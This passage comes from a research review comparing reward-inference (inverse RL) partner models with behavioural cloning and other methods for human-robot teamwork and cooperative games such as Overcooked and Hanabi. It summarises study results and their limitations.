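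After each move, the robot used maximum entropy IRL to update its estimate of the person's reward, which depended on their destination. It then predicted how the person would act for each destination and planned its own actions. Under its own separate reward, the robot lost 1 point for an action that the person resisted or that achieved nothing, and 0.33 points for staying passive when it could have helped. Looking one step ahead, the robot should therefore act only if it is at least 67% sure that the action is right.

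The copying robot repeated the last action it had seen the person take in the same position after starting from the same place. It did not represent the person's destination. Each participant made nine moves with each robot. The copying robot did better on the one move that repeated the previous trip from the same starting place. On most of the others, the IRL robot took more correct actions, and overall it took no more wrong actions than the copying robot. The schedule favoured IRL because only one move suited the copying robot's design.

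The IRL robot didn't reduce people's physical effort. The force they exerted over a move generally rose when the robot was more active, even if its actions were correct. People found its straight-line movements unnatural, and several wanted it to go faster. The robot had learned their preferred order of steps but not how they liked to carry out each step.

Participants nevertheless rated the task as easier with the IRL robot, said it understood their intentions and preferences better, and trusted it more. Their ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort did not differ significantly. Five of the twelve one-tailed questionnaire tests gave p values below 0.05, but the smallest was 0.006. A strict correction for twelve tests would require a value below about 0.004, so the individual differences in ratings are suggestive at best.

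Van der Spaa and colleagues also fed the recorded movements to a robot with plain maximum entropy IRL, which had no separate model of the person. It would have taken fewer correct actions than their method in most moves, which suggests that modelling the person separately helped. However, the copying robot was too simple to show whether the model of the person needed a reward. A policy cloned separately for each destination could also have waited for a sign of where the person was going and then helped them get there.

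### Dividing up the work

People may also care who does what. Someone unloading a dishwasher with a robot might happily leave it the cutlery but want to handle the glasses themselves. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) split the team's total reward into three parts: one for finishing the task, one for the person's preferred actions and one for the robot's. They gave the robot everything except the person's part, which it inferred from the person's choices with Bayesian IRL.

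To interpret a person's choice, the robot has to assume what the person expected it to do. Suppose a person reaches for a box that is too heavy to lift alone. If they expected help, they probably want the box moved. If they assumed the robot would act at random, the same choice would suggest an even stronger preference. Zhao and colleagues assumed that people expect the robot to do whatever best complements their own action. In a second version of the method, the robot also favoured actions that would let the person reveal more about their preferences.

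They compared both versions with ordinary maximum entropy IRL and with Fisac and colleagues' method, which assumes that the person is teaching. In simulations of a team clearing away objects, the new method did best with partners who expected the ideal response from the robot. It also did best with partners who treated all the robot's actions as equally likely, which none of the methods assumed. Fisac and colleagues' method did best with partners who taught. These results fit the earlier findings on misspecification, since the ranking of methods that infer rewards can change with the model of the person.

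Five people then played a version of the task on a computer, controlling one robot arm while the program controlled another. The table shows the average share of the best possible reward that the teams earned in the third and last round.

| Robot's method | Share of best reward |
|---|---|
| New method, seeking information | 86% |
| New method | 72% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 62% |
| Method that expects teaching | 48% |

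The participants also rated the collaboration as more fluent with both versions of the new method. With only five people, Zhao and colleagues rightly ran no significance tests. The low score for the method that expects teaching still matters, because Fisac and colleagues' impressive results came from simulations in which the cook did teach, and people who are busy with a task may not.

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inferred people's preferences from both their deliberate feedback and their work. Participants assembled pizzas while a robot passed them ingredients, and they could press buttons to approve or reject what it did. An approval means the robot's action was better than the alternatives, while a rejection means only that something else would have been better, so a rejection reveals less when there are many alternatives.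 People also give less feedback as they get busy.

The robot therefore treated each of the person's actions as a noisily rational choice. These actions are evidence about what the robot should do only if the person's preferences are the same for both roles. If someone puts the vegetables on before the cheese, for example, they probably want the robot to fetch the vegetables first. The assumption fails for people like the one with the dishwasher, who want to do something themselves so that the robot won't do it. The model also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward, without looking ahead. Candon and colleagues consider this reasonable for large steps such as fetching an ingredient, but not for tasks where the reward comes only at the end.

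In simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback produced more accurate estimates of the person's preferences than using only one. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real users. These experiments compare sources of information for inferring a reward, so they don't show whether a cloned model would have used the same information equally well.

### Trust in a robot that shares one's priorities

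A person will ignore good advice from a robot they don't trust. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) studied trust with a computer game in which a soldier searches 40 buildings for gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommends either sending in an armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds, or entering without it, which risks injury. The person then decides, and the robot uses Bayesian IRL to infer from their decisions how their reward weighs health against time.

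The inference has to allow for people who follow a recommendation because they trust it, and not because they would have chosen that action anyway. Bhat and colleagues assumed that

P(person follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t)q

where t is the person's trust, between 0 and 1, and q is the probability that the person would choose the recommended action under the noisily rational rule. Suppose t is 0.6. A person whose priorities favour the action (q = 0.8) follows the recommendation with probability 0.92, and one whose priorities oppose it (q = 0.2) still follows with probability 0.68. Following it multiplies the odds between these two explanations by only 1.4, whereas refusing it multiplies them by 4 in the other direction. The more a person trusts the robot, the less their agreement reveals about what they want.

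Twelve engineering students played the game with three robots. One kept a fixed reward and assumed the person shared it. Another inferred the person's reward and used it to predict their behaviour, but kept its own reward. The third also adopted the inferred reward as its own. The students trusted the third robot most and followed significantly more of its recommendations.

The group then examined whether this depended on what the robot knew about people's priorities at the start. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 54 students in two experiments. In one, the robots started with a good estimate of these priorities, based on earlier players of the same game. In the other, they started with no information about them. The group measured team performance by combining the health and time remaining, weighted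 by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand.

| Starting information and robot | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate, fixed reward | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Good estimate, inferred reward used only to predict | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Good estimate, inferred reward adopted | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| No information, fixed reward | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
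| No information, inferred reward used only to predict | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| No information, inferred reward adopted | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

When the robot lacked a good starting estimate, adopting the person's reward clearly raised trust, and participants also reported less frustration. When it had one, the differences in trust disappeared, and participants were less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on the fixed one, perhaps because its changes made it less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. Inferring an individual's reward therefore improved participants' experience of working with the robot more than the team's performance, and only when the robot would otherwise have started with the wrong priorities. The participants were students at one university who mostly put health first, so an average suited them better than it would suit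 a more varied group.

The robot that used the inferred reward only to predict people gained almost nothing. In this game, the benefit came from adopting the person's aims. Doing so suits a robot that gives advice, but the merging car had to accurately predict a driver whose aims it didn't share.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) again reports a benefit when the robot lacks good advance information. In its simulations, shared priorities mattered for trust mainly when the task was risky.

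### Learning from human teams

A robot can also learn its role by watching people who already work together. In *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) filmed pairs of people picking blemished onions out of a batch. A neural network turned the video into states and actions. From these, a two-agent version of AIRL learned one reward for the team and a policy for each worker. A physical robot then used one worker's policy to sort onions beside a person.

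Dec-AIRL reproduced the demonstrated behaviour more accurately than Co-GAIL, which imitates a pair of partners without inferring a reward meant for reuse, and another multi-agent version of AIRL. The robot was also better at avoiding clashes, such as reaching for the same onion as the person. But the other two methods assume that each worker knows the complete state, including whether the other has judged an onion to be bad. Dec-AIRL lets each policy depend only on what that worker can observe, and Sengadu Suresh and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this difference. The comparison is therefore little evidence of the value of the reward itself. The robot acted on its trained policy and didn't use the reward to plan for new conditions. The reward also depended on actions, and rewards of that kind transferred less well in Fu and colleagues' maze.

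A worker who has sorted onions for hours may become slower and less careful without wanting anything different. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration Using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025) extended the approach to partners who change during the task, for example through fatigue or loss of trust. The method learns how the reward and the policies depend on each worker's current type. The robot estimates its partner's type from their actions and adjusts its own behaviour. In a realistic produce-sorting task, the team sorted more than it did with a robot that did not model types. The gain therefore measures the value of tracking the partner's condition, which a cloned policy could in principle also do.

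*ARMCHAIR* (Caregnato-Neto, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) combines AIRL with a control method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. A group of mobile robots used it to support a person exploring an area, and decided autonomously when the person needed help. The robots avoided collisions, kept the team's communication network connected and improved the team's overall performance. The person was simulated, so the experiments test how well prediction and control work together more than how well the robots would predict a real person's behavior.

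Putting a person beside the robot doesn't always test that understanding either. *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an assembly task in which a robot can position parts alone but needs a person for the screws. Between screws, the person can wait or position other parts. Positioning parts speeds up the work but may leave the robot waiting for help. The training data came from simulated teams designed to finish the task with little human time and effort. In a pilot study, the researchers encouraged real participants to act as the learned human policy would. The pilot could therefore show that the two learned policies worked together on a physical robot, but not that the robot could adapt to someone who did the job in their own way.

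## Cooperative game studies: reward-based partner models and their rivals

In a computer game, researchers can pair several kinds of agent with dozens of strangers under the same conditions, which is hard to do with one robot arm. Most of this work uses Overcooked-AI, the game used in the onion-sharing study. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test of teamwork.

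Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it to earn 20 points for the team. The five original kitchens pose different problems. In the cramped one the cooks get in each other's way, in the ring-shaped one they have to agree on a direction, and in another neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. Both cooks know how the team scores, so the hard part is predicting how the other will go about it.

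### Why training with copies fails

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. This method produced programs that beat expert players at Go, but it works less well for teams, and Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why. Suppose a program in a competitive game picks a move that earns it 3 points against the opponent's best reply. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program gets 7. In a cooperative game, the program picks the move that earns the team 8 points if the partner replies well, but the team gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

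Agents trained by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, can also settle on habits that a stranger doesn't share. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues instead trained the agent with an imitation of people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained a cloned policy on each half. They had also tried GAIL, but cloning worked better. They then used PPO to train the agent to score as highly as possible in simulated games where the first clone controlled the other cook. The result approximates a best response to the clone, meaning the policy that scores highest with that partner. The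 second clone stood in for people in early tests, where the best response did much better than the self-play agents.

Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best response scored significantly higher overall than plain self-play and a variant that trains a population of agents together. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the stronger one in the other two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

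This experiment shows that human data is valuable even in a crude partner model. It did not test reward inference, because the game supplied the score and the successful partner model was trained by behavioural cloning. The self-play agents had trained with partners that pursued the same score people were asked to pursue, yet those partners predicted people's moves poorly. An IRL partner model could fail in the same way if it correctly inferred that someone wants soup but assumed they would plan like an expert.

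### Training partners with hidden preferences

Recording people takes time, so many later methods generate simulated training partners instead. One of the best known, fictitious co-play, runs self-play many times from different random starts. It saves half-trained versions to serve as less skilled partners, then trains a final agent with the whole pool. But every partner in the pool has learned to pursue the game's score, and people may care about other things.

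Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, demonstrate the problem in a kitchen with two recipes, one using three onions and the other three tomatoes. The tomatoes were further away, so all the co-play partners learned to cook only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the final agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

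Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives training partners reward functions of their own:

hidden reward = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ lists game events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and w gives each event a weight. A partner with a negative weight on handling onions, for example, will tend to leave them alone. The method builds the agent in four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random. For each set, train a partner to maximise its hidden reward while a temporary teammate maximises the game's score.
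2. Keep the partners whose event counts differ most, and discard near-duplicates.
3. Add an equal number of partners that pursue the ordinary score.
4. Train the final agent with partners drawn at random from this pool, so that it has to adapt to each one from its moves.

Like the rewards in classical IRL, these hidden rewards are weighted sums of features, but the method doesn't infer them from a person. Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of playing fits some hidden reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a reward of zero fits any behaviour. The pool is useful because the engineers chose events that people plausibly care about.

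Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned a separate group to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, clearly preferring the one trained with hidden preferences. They then tried to score as many points as possible. All the agents did about equally well in two simple onion kitchens, but that agent did significantly better in a harder one. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it averaged 383 points with people, compared with 317 to 324 for agents from three other invented pools, which tended to ignore the middle pot.

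In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only the new agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the other agents, averaging 340 points against their 325 to 344.

None of those rivals had trained with a partner cloned from human data. The study therefore shows that varied aims improve a pool of invented partners, but not that training with such a pool works better than training with human data. Yu and colleagues suggest that future work could draw the weights from rewards extracted from human data, which would make the method an application of IRL.

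### Generated partners and generated kitchens

Other researchers have widened the range of training partners without using hidden rewards. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative model called GAMMA. One part compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that captures a player's style, and another predicts the player's moves from those numbers. Choosing new numbers produces new partners, including blends of the recorded ones. The recordings can come from simulated agents or from people.

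In their study, 80 people played with nine kinds of agents in two difficult kitchens. In the more complex kitchen, which offers both onion and tomato soup, an agent trained with Carroll and colleagues' simple method, as the best response to an ordinary clone, averaged 85.3 points. An agent trained with generated partners averaged 93.1, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.426), so the simple method remained competitive there.

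Drawing partners at random wastes training on those the agent already plays well with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added an adversary that searches the generative model for difficult partners. If the adversary simply tried to lower the team's score, it would pick partners that stand in a corner. Their method, GOAT, has it maximise regret instead:

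regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

A partner that scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with a copy of itself, so its regret is at most zero. The adversary can only choose among partners the generative model already produces and cannot change the model, so it can't train a partner to sabotage the game.

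Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people, who each played six rounds with different agents. In the kitchen with two recipes, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In the simpler kitchen, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score. The generative model learned from simulated agents, so GOAT used no human data.

All of these agents trained in the same kitchens where they later played with people. Carroll and colleagues (2019) wondered whether self-play would work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since that might make it learn more general habits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. They first trained several self-play agents on a stream of randomly generated kitchens.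 They then trained a final agent across many kitchens, pairing it with versions of these agents from early, middle and late in their training. The final agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of the original kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in each. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The fifth was a self-play agent that had trained in many kitchens but never with other partners, so kitchen variety alone did not explain the result. A simpler foraging task separated the effect of varied partners from that of varied environments more clearly. With new partners and new goal locations, the self-play agent earned about half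 as much reward as the agent trained with varied partners.

The case for IRL rests largely on its use in unfamiliar situations, but here an agent handled new people in new kitchens without inferring a reward or using any human data. However, the game's score was known and a program could generate endless kitchens similar to the test ones, which may not be true elsewhere. The human study also left out GAMMA, GOAT and the best response to a clone, so it doesn't establish which approach works best with people.

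### Keeping a person's options open

An agent can also help without knowing the score. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions affect what happens later:

empowerment = E[ log( P(future state | state, person's action) / P(future state | state) ) ]

Suppose someone in a corridor is equally likely to try to step forward or stay put, but a crate blocks the way. They end up in the same place whatever they do, so their empowerment is zero. If a robot moves the crate, their choice determines where they end up, and their empowerment rises to one bit. The robot doesn't have to know whether they want to go through.

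The assistant learns to maximize the discounted sum of this quantity. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, this sum gives a lower bound on the average reward a noisily rational person earns. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so a person with one unusual goal might gain much less. Some goals also require giving up options. In Myers and colleagues' example, a family that decides to have a child can then travel to fewer places, so an assistant that protected the family's options would work against that decision.

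They tested the method in Overcooked with a cloned human as the partner. The table shows the average score.

| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the partner's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Earlier empowerment method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred a reward did no better than random behaviour in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so beating it is little evidence against reward inference in general. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that no real people took part. The earlier empowerment method, *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), helped real users in simpler tasks, but it estimates empowerment from random simulated futures, which works poorly in complex environments.

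### A reward for each cook

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, do infer rewards in Overcooked, with a separate one for each player. The value of one cook's action depends on what the other cook does at the same time. The method therefore learns an average value for each action:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over the other players' likely actions a₋ᵢ

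It assumes that each player chooses noisily according to these averages, and adjusts the averages until they fit the recordings. It then computes each player's reward from them, much like the single-agent methods that compute rewards from action values.

The demonstrators were simulated experts, who averaged 24.3 points in short games of 50 steps. Policies trained with the new method averaged 13.2, and those from the best rival IRL method 8.5. Cloned policies averaged 0.01, so they almost never delivered a soup. Their low score may partly reflect the small set of recordings, apparently only about 2,000 steps, or 40 games, and the fact that the IRL methods also practised in the kitchen while the clones did not.

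The trained cooks played only with each other, in the same kitchen as the demonstrators. The experiment shows that inferring rewards can help reproduce a team's behaviour from few recordings, but it doesn't test whether a reward inferred from one cook helps an agent work with that cook.

### What a little human data buys in Hanabi

Unlike Overcooked players, who can see the whole kitchen, players of the card game Hanabi see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited number of hints to play the cards in the right order. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. Private codes are a serious risk in Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

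In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website and released 1,858 of them. They used the full set to train models that imitate human players, then improved the models through self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. The resulting stand-ins for human players correctly predicted 63% of people's moves in games held back from training.

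The table shows how well different agents played with these stand-ins, and how far off they were in predicting people's moves in unseen games.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, designed to avoid private codes | None | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 3.52 |
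| Clone improved through self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone of the full dataset | About 101,000 | 22.6 | 5.00 |

The clone predicted people best but played worst, because a few mistakes in unfamiliar positions are enough to lose the whole game. It was much more useful as a training partner, since an agent trained with it scored nine points more than one trained through self-play. The method that used no human data did better still, and the best response to a clone overtook it only with about 54 times as many games.

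With three players, the best response to a clone fell to 11.9 points, behind the 14.0 scored by a clone improved through self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small human datasets. No agent in the challenge inferred a reward, and the agents played with stand-ins instead of live people. The stand-ins had learned only from people who follow one well-known family of conventions, so the scores may not apply to casual players.

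### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have trained two agents from the same human recordings, one with an IRL partner model and the other with a cloned one, and tested both with real people in new layouts. The merging experiment compared the two partner models, but with simulated drivers. The sharing study inferred rewards from people and applied them in new kitchens, but had no people play in those kitchens.

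Two other Overcooked studies come close. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) starts its model of a human player from optimal play, then uses a small amount of data to learn how the player departs from it. The model has some of the structure of IRL, and the study tests how well it generalises. But the model uses the game's score instead of inferring a reward, and the users were simulated so that the researchers could compare the model with the truth. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used real people. It trained agents on recordings of people playing together and tested them on tasks with new bonuses, such as double points when the human partner delivers the soup. The kitchens were not new, however, and the agents did not infer their partners' rewards.

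To run the missing experiment, researchers could record people in several kitchens and fit both partner models to the same games. Carroll and colleagues' clone could be a starting point, since most of its inputs are relative positions, such as where the nearest onion is, which still make sense in a new kitchen. Each agent would then need equal practice with its own partner model in the new kitchens, or the comparison would partly measure differences in practice. Including an agent trained without human data, like Zhang and colleagues', would show whether either model improved results enough to justify recording people.

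The choice of kitchens could decide the result. If people differ mainly in habits, such as which way they walk around a ring, the clone has the advantage, because a reward for soup doesn't specify direction. If they differ in what they want to cook, and the tomatoes are somewhere else in the new kitchen, the reward-based model should predict the detour, which is absent from the clone's training data. A fair test would need both kinds of kitchen. With onion soup alone, an inferred reward could add little to the score the agent already has.
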